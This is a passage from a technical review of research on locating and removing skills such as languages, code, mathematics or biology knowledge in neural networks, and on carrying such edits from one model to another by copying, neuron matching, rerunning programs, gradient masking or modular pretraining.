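Mondal and colleagues conclude that setting these neurons to zero does not significantly reduce task performance. That fits the XNLI results, where no score fell by more than 1.5 points, but not the XQuAD results. On XQuAD in Vietnamese, Llama's score fell by 4 points and Mistral's by 30, although the two models had started out about equal. In Hindi, the two models' losses were nearly the same. The drop in one model is therefore a poor predictor of the drop in another, even for the same language and task.

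Mondal and colleagues mainly wanted to improve performance in languages with little training data, and they mostly failed. Setting the neurons to values typical of the target language gave no consistent improvement, and neither did fine-tuning them. In Llama, setting the Chinese LAPE neurons to their average activation lowered the XQuAD score from 77.5 to 62.8. Doing the same to Chinese neurons chosen by a different measure raised the score to 80.7. The two measures had selected largely different neurons. The researchers suspect that many language neurons also carry information about the task, and that overwriting their activations destroys this information.

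Later results suggest that the failure is specific to these interventions. Gurgurov and colleagues added the average activation to the existing one instead of replacing it, and reported modest gains, including up to 10% in translation. In the 2026 study, they trained the language neurons' weights. This improved performance in the target languages more than training the same number of random neurons, and barely changed general knowledge scores.

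### A lesion study of six models

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed individual weights instead of whole neurons. They used two models each from the LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on English, Chinese and French, and scored every weight by multiplying it by its gradient. This gave a core set of weights that mattered for all three languages and a separate set for each language. They then zeroed the top 1% of each set.

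Cui and colleagues measured how well a model's activations predicted brain scans from 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Zeroing the core weights reduced the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity by an average of 60.32%. Zeroing one language's weights had a smaller effect, which was strongest for native speakers of that language. They show this match between weights and native language in detail for one Mistral model and otherwise average over all six models, which could hide an exception in a single model.

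The core result probably largely reflects general damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing the core weights raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, so the model could no longer predict text. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The result is useful for skill removal because it shows that a very small set of shared weights can be essential to everything a model does, so a search for one language's weights has to exclude them. The study cannot show whether the weights recur at the same depth, because the researchers took the core weights in equal proportion from every layer.

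### Skill neurons in RoBERTa and T5

*On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* (Ackermann and Ohmer, 2023) tested whether a list of skill neurons still works when the inputs change. It applied the skill-neuron method, developed on RoBERTa-base, to Google's T5-base as well. In both models, the most predictive neurons tended to be in the upper layers. Zeroing the most predictive 1–15% of neurons reduced accuracy much more than zeroing random ones.

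They then used adversarial examples, which contain small changes, such as typos or synonyms, meant to mislead a model. For each of three tasks, they ranked the neurons by predictivity on the ordinary examples and again on the adversarial ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.57 to 0.84 in T5 and about zero in RoBERTa. Many T5 neurons are inactive on nearly all text and rank low both times, which inflates T5's correlations, but a clear difference between the models remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Ablating neurons found on ordinary examples also harmed T5's performance on adversarial ones, but in RoBERTa it did no more harm than ablating random neurons.

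The contrast is weaker evidence of a difference between model families than it seems. The adversarial examples had been tested against BERT and RoBERTa models, which put RoBERTa at a disadvantage. Its accuracy was below 50% on all three tasks, so there was little skill left to ablate. T5 reached about 60% on two tasks, but on one of these, always giving the more common answer would score 59%. Still, the results show that a list of neurons made from clean examples may miss those that matter when the wording changes, so this needs to be tested in each new model.

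### Analogy neurons in one model and maps of thirty

In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) looked for neurons that represent patterns found in many subjects, such as a tipping point or "winner takes all". He gave Qwen3.8-27B short texts and asked it to name the pattern and the subject. He then set the neurons for the pattern to zero and asked again. The paper makes claims about many models, but he ran this ablation only on Qwen3.8-27B.

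| Claim | Evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a pattern's neurons removes the pattern and leaves the subject | Ablation, shown on 14 selected texts | Qwen3.8-27B |
| Languages, subjects and patterns are strongest at different depths | Maps of neurons, without ablation | 30 models from eleven families |
| Patterns that are close together in one model are close in others | Comparison of the patterns, without ablation | 16 models from eleven families |

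On the 14 texts, the ablation changed the pattern in the model's output, but the output still included the subject. Ablating at least as many random neurons in every layer changed neither answer. Nordfors chose these texts after running the test on a larger set. On most of the larger set, the ablation removed the pattern and random ablation did not, but he says it was less common for the subject to remain. He gives no rates.

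One of the selected cases also suggests broader damage. After the ablation, the model described the subject of a sensible passage about ecosystem collapse as "Ecological Nonsense", which counted as naming the subject correctly. Each set contained 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model, while Han and colleagues needed only 0.1% for their targeted damage.

The maps suggest a common arrangement, with languages in the outer layers, patterns in the middle and subjects in between. But in the Gemma 4 models this arrangement was confined to the first layers, so searching at the usual depth would miss it. Nordfors also states that each model uses its own neurons, so the claim about 16 models is about how the patterns relate to each other, not which units recur. He released the neuron sets but not the method for finding them, so other researchers can repeat the ablation in Qwen but cannot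 run the search in another family.

### Removing code and mathematics

*Dissecting Language Models*, by Nicholas Pochinkov and Nandi Schoots, gives a direct comparison of the same removal in several families. Their method, selective pruning, scores each neuron by its average absolute activation on code relative to general text:

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{\text{mean of } |a_n| \text{ on code}}{\text{mean of } |a_n| \text{ on general text} + \epsilon}$$

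The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6, while one that averages 0.6 on both scores about 1. The researchers removed the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated all the scores and repeated this until no neurons were left. Recalculating matters because other neurons can take over the function of those removed.

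After every step, they measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly in code and in general text. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between the two drops in accuracy, and a larger gap means the removal was more selective.

| Model | Removing MLP neurons | Removing attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
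| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

The procedure was selective in all four families, but the selectivity gap for MLP neurons was 29% larger in OPT than in Pythia. The best kind of unit to remove also varied. In OPT, removing MLP neurons was twice as selective as removing attention neurons (single coordinates of a head's output before the final matrix $W_O$), but in Pythia the two were equally selective.

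Even in the most favourable family, removing code ability also substantially harmed performance on other text. In OPT-6.7B, an 80% loss on code came with a 20% loss on general text. When the general loss was kept to 5%, the loss on code was only about 35%. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was even harder.

Pochinkov and Schoots point out that Pythia was the only one of these families trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, although they had expected the opposite. The four models also differ in activation function, training data and purpose, so comparing them cannot establish whether dropout has this effect.

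Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found more uniform results in *Math Neurosurgery*. They removed individual weights from Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B and three Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of its input, summed over 500 mathematics problems, and scored it again over 500 examples of reading comprehension or general knowledge. They then removed the weights that scored in the top few percent for mathematics but not for the other task.

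In all five models, removing these weights eliminated the ability to solve school mathematics problems. Losses on the other tasks were similar to those from removing random weights. When weights were chosen by the same scores without the subtraction step, removing them destroyed the other abilities too. LAPE gave inconsistent results across models when applied to mathematics instead of languages, so a score that works for one kind of skill in several families may fail for another kind in the same families.

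The researchers tried eight cutoffs from 0.01% to 15% and reported the one that worked best for each model. Word problems also require several correct steps in a row, so accuracy can fall to zero while part of the skill remains. But removing the weights also eliminated performance on mathematics problems from other sources, so the weights were not specific to one dataset.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the mathematics weights were spread almost evenly over the layers, so knowing their depth would not shorten a search. The same method can also select layers at different depths in models with the same number of layers. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) used a single score to choose which whole layers to cut from small models in four families, with the aim of making the models smaller rather than removing a skill. Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B both have 16 layers, but the chosen layers were 12 and 13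 in Llama, and 8 and 13 in OLMo.

*SCALPEL* (2026) suppressed 24 skills in a single model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using small trained changes to its weights. Performance fell on almost every targeted skill, though spatial reasoning improved slightly. Repeating this test in several model families would show whether some skills are easy to separate across families or only in particular models.

### What a rerun needs

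Repeating a removal in a new model takes data for the skill, control data for the abilities to keep, a scoring pass, a sweep over cutoffs, and tests for side effects and relearning. The same data can be used for every model, but the scoring, sweep and tests have to be repeated for each one.

The search needs only a modest amount of data. Christ and colleagues used 500 examples of each kind. A single example of each was enough to remove most of the mathematical ability, but the removal then harmed other tasks more. With at least 100 examples, two random samples gave weight lists that overlapped by about 95% in Llama 3.2 1B. LAPE used 100 to 500 MB of text per language. The choice of control data probably matters more than the amount, because subtracting the weights for reading comprehension does nothing to protect physics, for example.

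Scoring takes little compute if it only requires running the model on the data, as it does for LAPE, selective pruning and *Math Neurosurgery*. Pochinkov and Schoots ran their main experiments, on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, on a single RTX 4090 graphics card. The lesion study first required fine-tuning all the weights of each model, and the compute this took limited the study to models of about 14 billion parameters.

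The sweep takes more work, because every cutoff produces another model to evaluate. Eight cutoffs with five random samples each, as in *Math Neurosurgery*, produce 40 pruned models for every control dataset. The steps between cutoffs also have to be small. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), models specialised for one task were close to failure after losing the 5% of neurons most selective for that task. At about 10%, they often produced meaningless text, so a benchmark score of zero would show only that the model no longer works.

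Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, found a similarly abrupt collapse when they retrained Qwen3-8B to lose the programming language Perl. Editing all 36 layers at once reduced the share of Perl problems the model solved from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. Their experiments changed weights by training instead of ablating units, but they are a good example for the remaining tests because they checked whether the generated programs ran correctly, which is stricter than measuring next-token accuracy.

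To check for side effects, they tested the most closely related skills they wanted to keep. They allowed the share of problems solved to fall by at most 10 percentage points in Python and in Bash, another programming language, and set a separate limit for general text. Editing a single layer met these limits in all five runs, while wider edits met them in at most two of five.

A skill can also seem to be gone because it was tested in only one way. In a separate experiment, Proud and Fram trained Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and it refused all 159 they tried. They then asked it to judge possible answers with yes or no. When the correct answer was among the options, the model preferred it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% before training.

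Relearning is the hardest test to pass. All five successful single-layer edits failed it, because training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost Perl ability. The test also requires a high enough learning rate. With eight examples and the lowest learning rate, 82% of the recovery disappeared when the researchers evaluated the model in the 16-bit format typical of released models. At learning rates at least ten times higher, nearly all of the recovery remained.

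Pochinkov and Schoots did not test relearning after selective pruning because of the cost of retraining, so it is unknown whether ablating neurons would slow recovery. The ideal test would compare the pruned model with one that never had the skill. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) made this kind of comparison with small models trained on SMILES, a text notation for molecules. Models that had never learned to write ring structures needed 4 to 11 times as much training text to acquire the skill as models that had once had it. Developers of large models rarely have such a comparison model, since they would need to train a second model without the skill's data.

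## Carrying an edit over to another model

A developer could try four ways to avoid starting over with each new model. The first is to copy the weight changes from the old model into the new one. The second is to match units between the two models and translate the changes before copying them. The third is to keep the program that made the changes and rerun it on the new model. The fourth is to train the new model so that the skill is placed in units chosen beforehand, so nobody has to search for them.

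### Copying an edit or rerunning its program

Copying, matching and rerunning can be compared directly in an experiment by Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*. They had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, write programs that give a trained network a new ability by changing its weights directly, without further training. A program $p$ takes the network's weights $W$ and some information about the task $I$, such as 64 labelled examples, and computes

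$$W' = p(W, I), \qquad \Delta W = W' - W$$

The edit is the change in weights, $\Delta W$. It can be carried over to another network either by copying, which adds the same $\Delta W$ to that network's weights, or by rerunning the same code with that network's own weights and examples, which gives a different $\Delta W$.

The main comparison used small vision transformers with 3.7 million weights, which split an image into patches and process each patch as a token. The first network sorted small pictures into ten categories with 89% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 36% with heavy random noise and 59% with very low contrast. Claude wrote five programs to fix the noise problem and five to fix the contrast problem.

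The first noise program measured how noise shifts the network's activations and looked for neurons that were nearly idle on clean images. In each of three layers, it rewrote two of these neurons to switch on when a token has moved in the noise direction and subtract the shift. This changed only 3,846 weights, and accuracy on clean images stayed almost the same.

Li and colleagues then tested five networks with the same design but different random seeds. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the first program of each kind. All figures come from the same 4,000 held-out images per condition, which were not used to write or choose the programs.

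| | Noise program | Contrast program |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | +31.62 | +17.93 |
| Edit copied to the other five | −0.10 | −0.56 |
| Edit copied after matching units | −0.01 | +4.17 |
| Program rerun on the other five | +28.14 | +17.14 |

On the final test images, the two reruns gained 28.57 and 16.04 points. All ten programs showed the same contrast. Their copied edits changed accuracy on the 4,000 images by between −1.42 and +0.01 points on average, while reruns kept 83% to 110% of the original gain on the test images.

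The matching, which used activations on 2,048 clean images, failed. After the networks were put in the same order, the programs' choices of neurons in a new network corresponded to their original ones in only 3 of 28 positions. One likely reason is that the programs look for idle neurons, which have little activity to match. The noise program also chose different layers, using blocks 2, 3 and 6 in one network instead of the original 2, 4 and 6.

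The program worked because it could find suitable neurons in each network, but the neurons it found in different networks were mostly not counterparts. A successful rerun is therefore not evidence that units recur.

The benefit of rerunning also doesn't depend on a language model writing the program. When Li and colleagues applied the first network's best fine-tuning settings unchanged to the other five, fine-tuning kept 89% and 98% of its own, smaller gains. Both approaches compute the changes afresh from the new network's weights and data. Writing a program for a vision transformer cost between $7 and $13, whereas rerunning one takes a few minutes and needs no further calls to the language model.

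A rerun can still go wrong if the new network breaks one of the program's assumptions. In one test, the researchers applied the noise edit and then reran a contrast program written for the unedited network. That program searched for neurons that were idle on clean images, found the two that now corrected for noise, and overwrote them. The network then misclassified about 1,200 more of 4,000 noisy images than before. A developer who removes several skills one after another could run into a similar problem.

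These experiments are only indirect evidence about removing skills. The programs add abilities, the networks process images, and they are thousands of times smaller than the language models in which Han and colleagues ablated skills. The reruns also used only one design. But there is little reason to expect copying to work better for removals, because neuron numbering doesn't carry over between independently trained models. Copying an edit that zeroes certain neurons would amount to ablating a random set from the same layers.

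### Models with shared starting weights

Copying works much better when two models descend from the same pretrained model. Li and colleagues repeated the test on five ResNet-18s, image networks without attention layers, which they had fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. Copied edits kept 96% and 87% of the gains from rerunning the two programs, again on the 4,000 held-out images. The network design changed along with the starting weights, so the comparison with the vision transformers doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights. Still, the result is what one would expect if most neurons keep their function during fine-tuning.

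Large language models with a common ancestor also share many of the neurons they use for a task. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also takes images. Both descend from the Qwen2.5 language model. For each model, the researchers listed the neurons whose removal noticeably changed its output on every question in a mathematics set. They used "neuron" broadly, to mean any single row or column of an attention or MLP matrix.

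The two lists contained 6,312 distinct neurons, and 4,703 of them (74.5%) were on both. Each list included more than 80% of the other. Most of the shared neurons were in one kind of attention matrix, which raises the overlap expected by chance, but probably to nowhere near this level.

Cui and colleagues switched off the shared neurons in three models that process images and text, and scores on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, fell to zero. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers and matrices did much less damage. The researchers conclude that the shared neurons are necessary for reasoning and specific to it.

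The evidence that these neurons are specific to mathematics is weak. Many MathVista questions are multiple choice, so a model that had lost only its mathematical ability would still get some right by guessing. A score of zero suggests that the models stopped giving usable answers. The search also did not exclude neurons that matter for ordinary text, which are the most likely to be on every list.

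The researchers also used the overlap to transplant ability from one model to the other. They took the difference between the source model's weights and the target model's, kept its $r$ strongest directions, and added the result only at the shared neurons $S$:

$$\widetilde W = W_{\text{target}} + \beta\, M_S\big(\Delta^{(r)}\big), \qquad \Delta = W_{\text{source}} - W_{\text{target}}$$

Here $M_S$ sets all entries outside $S$ to zero, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the change. Cui and colleagues report that the edit improved performance on mathematics problems with images while preserving visual perception. The subtraction makes sense only because the models started from the same weights.

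A developer who has a list of skill neurons for one fine-tuned version can therefore reasonably try it on another version of the same base model before searching again. The list would still need testing, because overlap can be much lower for other lists, as it was for the neurons linked to false answers in Gemma 3 and MedGemma. Even a mostly correct list may miss enough neurons that the skill remains after the edit.

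### Translating a change by reordering neurons

A model retrained from scratch doesn't share starting weights with the previous release. *Git Re-Basin* proposed dealing with this by reordering one network's neurons to line up with the other's. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*. Their method, TransFusion, carries fine-tuning from an old release to a new one.

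The change made by fine-tuning is a list of differences, $\tau = \theta_A^{\text{ft}} - \theta_A$, with one number per weight. TransFusion finds a reordering $\pi$ that lines A up with B, applies it to the change, and adds the result to B:

$$\theta_B^{\text{new}} = \theta_B + \alpha\,\pi(\tau)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Finding the reordering is an assignment problem. In a single layer, suppose neuron $i$ in B has weights $w_i^B$ and its partner in A is neuron $P(i)$. The best pairing maximises

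$$\sum_i w_i^B \cdot w_{P(i)}^A$$

with each neuron used exactly once. Suppose B1 has a similarity of 9 with A1 and 8 with A2, while B2 has a similarity of 8 with A1 and 3 with A2. Pairing the most similar neurons first joins B1 to A1 and leaves B2 with A2, for a total of 12. The best assignment joins B1 to A2 and B2 to A1, for a total of 16. The Hungarian algorithm finds this optimum efficiently, even for thousands of neurons.

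In a network with several layers, reordering the neurons in one layer also reorders the inputs to the next. The full problem is therefore

$$\max_{P_1, \dots, P_{L-1}} \; \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big\langle W_\ell^B,\; P_\ell\, W_\ell^A\, P_{\ell-1}^{\top} \big\rangle$$

where $P_\ell$ is the reordering of layer $\ell$, the angle brackets multiply two matrices entry by entry and add up the results, and $P_0$ and $P_L$ leave the network's inputs and outputs in place. Solving this for all layers at once is NP-hard. *Git Re-Basin* instead solves it for one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. This doesn't guarantee the best overall solution.

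Mixing coordinates from different attention heads when reordering changes what the model computes, so TransFusion first pairs whole heads between the two models. It does this by comparing the singular values of their query, key and value matrices, which don't depend on the order of the rows and columns. It then reorders coordinates only within each pair of heads. It also makes sure that the two vectors added at each residual connection are in the same order.

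Rinaldi and colleagues tested this on two releases of CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. The releases had the same design but different training data. The table gives the new release's accuracy and how many percentage points each method changed it by.

| Task | New release | Change copied | *Git Re-Basin* | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 49.02% | −7.62 | +0.95 | +4.95 |
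| Textures (DTD) | 47.50% | −0.15 | −0.91 | +0.21 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43.42% | −5.39 | +0.76 | +1.10 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 45.97% | −22.00 | +0.79 | +3.64 |

Reordering turned a harmful change into a slightly helpful one. TransFusion also barely changed accuracy on an unrelated set of images, while plain copying lowered it by up to 16 points. On four text tasks, TransFusion gained 2.5 to 6.5 points.

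These gains are small compared with those from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning brought the old release to well over 95% on every image task except textures, so even on satellite images TransFusion carried over only about a tenth of the possible improvement. One reason may be that reordering corrects only one kind of difference between models. Two transformers can also differ by a rotation of the residual stream, and they may have learned different intermediate steps.

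The method's main advantage is that it needs no data, so a developer can use it even if the original training examples are no longer available. The developer also needs to compute the reordering only once for each pair of releases and can reuse it for any number of fine-tuning changes.

### Filtering a change with the new model's gradients

A different approach leaves the neurons in their original order and discards the parts of the change that would harm the new model. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, call this method GradFix. It computes the gradient $g$ of the new model's loss on a few labelled examples. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each weight would increase the loss, so a useful change should have the opposite sign. GradFix keeps only the entries of $\tau$ that do:

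$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \operatorname{sign}(\tau_i) = \operatorname{sign}(-g_i) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \delta_i = \alpha\, m_i\, \tau_i$$

Suppose three weights have $\tau = (0.3, -0.2, 0.1)$ and $g = (-1, -2, 0.5)$, with $\alpha = 1$. To a first approximation, adding a change to the weights alters the loss by the dot product of that change with $g$. Copying all of $\tau$ gives $-0.3 + 0.4 + 0.05 = +0.15$, so the loss goes up. Only the first entry of $\tau$ has the opposite sign to the matching entry of $g$, and keeping it alone gives $-0.3$, so the loss goes down. The mask keeps only entries that contribute negative terms like this one, so a masked change never increases the loss if it is small enough for the approximation to hold.

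With few examples, the gradient is noisy. GradFix therefore takes the sign of each example's gradient separately and lets the majority decide. If a single example gives the right sign with probability $p > 1/2$, and examples are independent, then the majority of $N$ examples is right with probability at least

$$1 - \exp\!\big(-2N(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2\big)$$

When $p$ is 0.6, the formula guarantees more than 99.99% for 500 examples but only 18% for ten. Several of the experiments used one example per class, which is ten examples for satellite images. The formula therefore does little to explain why the method works with so few examples.

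The results below are averages over five image tasks for a different pair of CLIP releases.

| Method | Labelled images per class | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New release alone | 0 | 54.4% |
| Change copied | 0 | 54.8% |
| TransFusion | 0 | 55.7% |
| Short fine-tuning | 1 | 59.9% |
| GradFix | 1 | 64.5% |
| Mask based on the signs of full fine-tuning | All | 85.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | All | 94.7% |

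In this retest, TransFusion gained less than 3 points on every task. Copying did much less harm than in the earlier experiments, probably because the researchers tuned the strength $\alpha$ instead of fixing it at 1. GradFix closed about a quarter of the gap to full fine-tuning. In a text test that carried changes from one version of the T5 language model to another, using 50 examples per class, GradFix raised average accuracy from 43.5% to 58.5%, compared with 89.4% for full fine-tuning.

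It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the old model. In one variant, Rinaldi and colleagues kept only the size of each entry in $\tau$ and took every sign from the new model's gradient. With one image per class, this worked almost exactly as well as GradFix (64.2%). The signs of the old changes were apparently of little use by themselves, but the sizes may have helped by showing which weights had changed most. Shuffling the sizes while keeping the gradient's signs would show whether they did.

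Both translation methods were designed to add skills. Earlier work suggests that subtracting a fine-tuning change can suppress what the model learned from it, so a developer could in principle translate a removal too. But if a removal carried over as incompletely as these additions did, most of the skill would remain. GradFix also needs labelled examples and a pass through the new model, and a developer who has those could usually rerun the original search on the new model instead.

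### Choosing a skill's location during training

All of these methods start from a model in which training has already decided where the skill goes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control this decision instead. In ordinary training, the gradient from each piece of text can change any weight in the network. Gradient routing restricts which parts a given piece of text can change. It multiplies the gradient on each connection by a factor $\alpha$ that depends on the text:

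$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and the sum runs over every part $u$ of the network that takes the output of $v$ as input. A factor of 1 gives ordinary training, and a factor of 0 blocks the gradient. The model's predictions use the whole network as usual.

While training a 700-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed the gradients for 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Ablating those neurons after training raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text. The researchers then trained the model briefly on general text and tried to restore the virology knowledge with two examples. The loss was still 0.18 higher than before the ablation on virology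 text but only 0.03 higher on general text, so the removal was selective only after this further training.

Routing can affect more than the text it targets. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream, but tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that coordinate too. They call this effect absorption. Once a reserved part of the network has become useful for a topic, the network also uses it for related text, which reduces the pressure on the rest of the network to learn the topic. Absorption matters because developers can't label all the text that teaches a skill.

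Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer of a 254-million-parameter model, then trained it on Wikipedia, aiming to remove its knowledge of biology. The training rules depended on each article's label.

| Text | Active during prediction | Weights that training changes |
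|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The whole model | Only the reserved units |
| Labelled as other topics | Everything except the reserved units | Everything except the reserved units |
| Unlabelled | The whole model | All |

After training, they set the reserved units to zero. The remaining model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with about 1% of the compute. On general topics, the drop in performance was equivalent to using 5% or 6% less compute (the paper gives both figures). In medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it was equivalent to using 38% less. This was better than leaving all articles in those fields out of the training data (67%), but worse than leaving out only biology (7%).

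The removal was also much harder to reverse than one made after training. Shilov and colleagues had to fine-tune the model on 92 million tokens of biology text to restore its normal level of biology knowledge. A model treated with RMU, which removes knowledge from a finished model, needed only 13 million, while models that had never seen the articles labelled as biology needed 85 to 92 million. Some of the resistance came from the model being slightly weaker overall, but the resistance remained comparable to that of a model trained without those articles.

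A separate test measured how well the method works when some labels are missing. The researchers trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its Spanish, and left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After ablation, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of Spanish. The share of the unlabelled Spanish that leaked into the rest of the network fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, although all of these models are very small.

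The strict version has a drawback for developers who want to keep a full model for trusted users. The Wikipedia model was already poor at biology before ablation, with a loss equivalent to 85% less compute. Shilov and colleagues reduced the 85% to 30% by relaxing the rules, but the removal was less complete.

### Removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took this approach to larger models and several skills at once. Their method, GRAM, adds small extra MLP modules next to the main one in every layer, with one module for each skill. The layer's output is

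$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main module, which is always on, and $m_i$ is 1 or 0 depending on whether the module for skill $i$ is switched on.

A model with 800 million parameters was trained on general text, with added modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the network only half the time. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it.

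Switching off a module in GRAM had about the same effect as training a separate model without that skill's data. Training separate models for five different sets of skills would take five runs, while GRAM needs one. The modules also worked together, as the model was as good at virology with all four switched on as with the virology module alone.

A simpler method, which trains the base model on general text only and then trains a small adapter for each skill, did nearly as well as GRAM when every text had a correct label. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, GRAM removed skills more thoroughly. After removal, the GRAM model was as good at the removed skills as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both the adapters and ordinary data filtering. Such figures don't fall to zero even with perfect labels, because general text teaches much of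 the language that specialised text uses.

With GRAM, a skill's location no longer depends on the random seed, which helps anyone who has to remove the same skill from many models. The experiments up to 800 million parameters used three training runs with different seeds, and the virology module was in the same place each time because the researchers had put it there. GRAM's results also stayed close to those of data filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the two largest sizes had only one run each.

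The evidence has gaps that matter in practice. Roland and colleagues measured loss on text, not whether the models could carry out dangerous tasks. Their test of relearning was mild, with about half a million tokens per skill. They don't know whether the separation survives the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Skills that overlap heavily with useful knowledge may be impossible to separate by any method.

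The developer also has to choose the skills before training begins and label enough text for each one. The method cannot help with a model that already exists, because ordinary training has already put the skill in units that nobody chose, and moving it requires training the model again.
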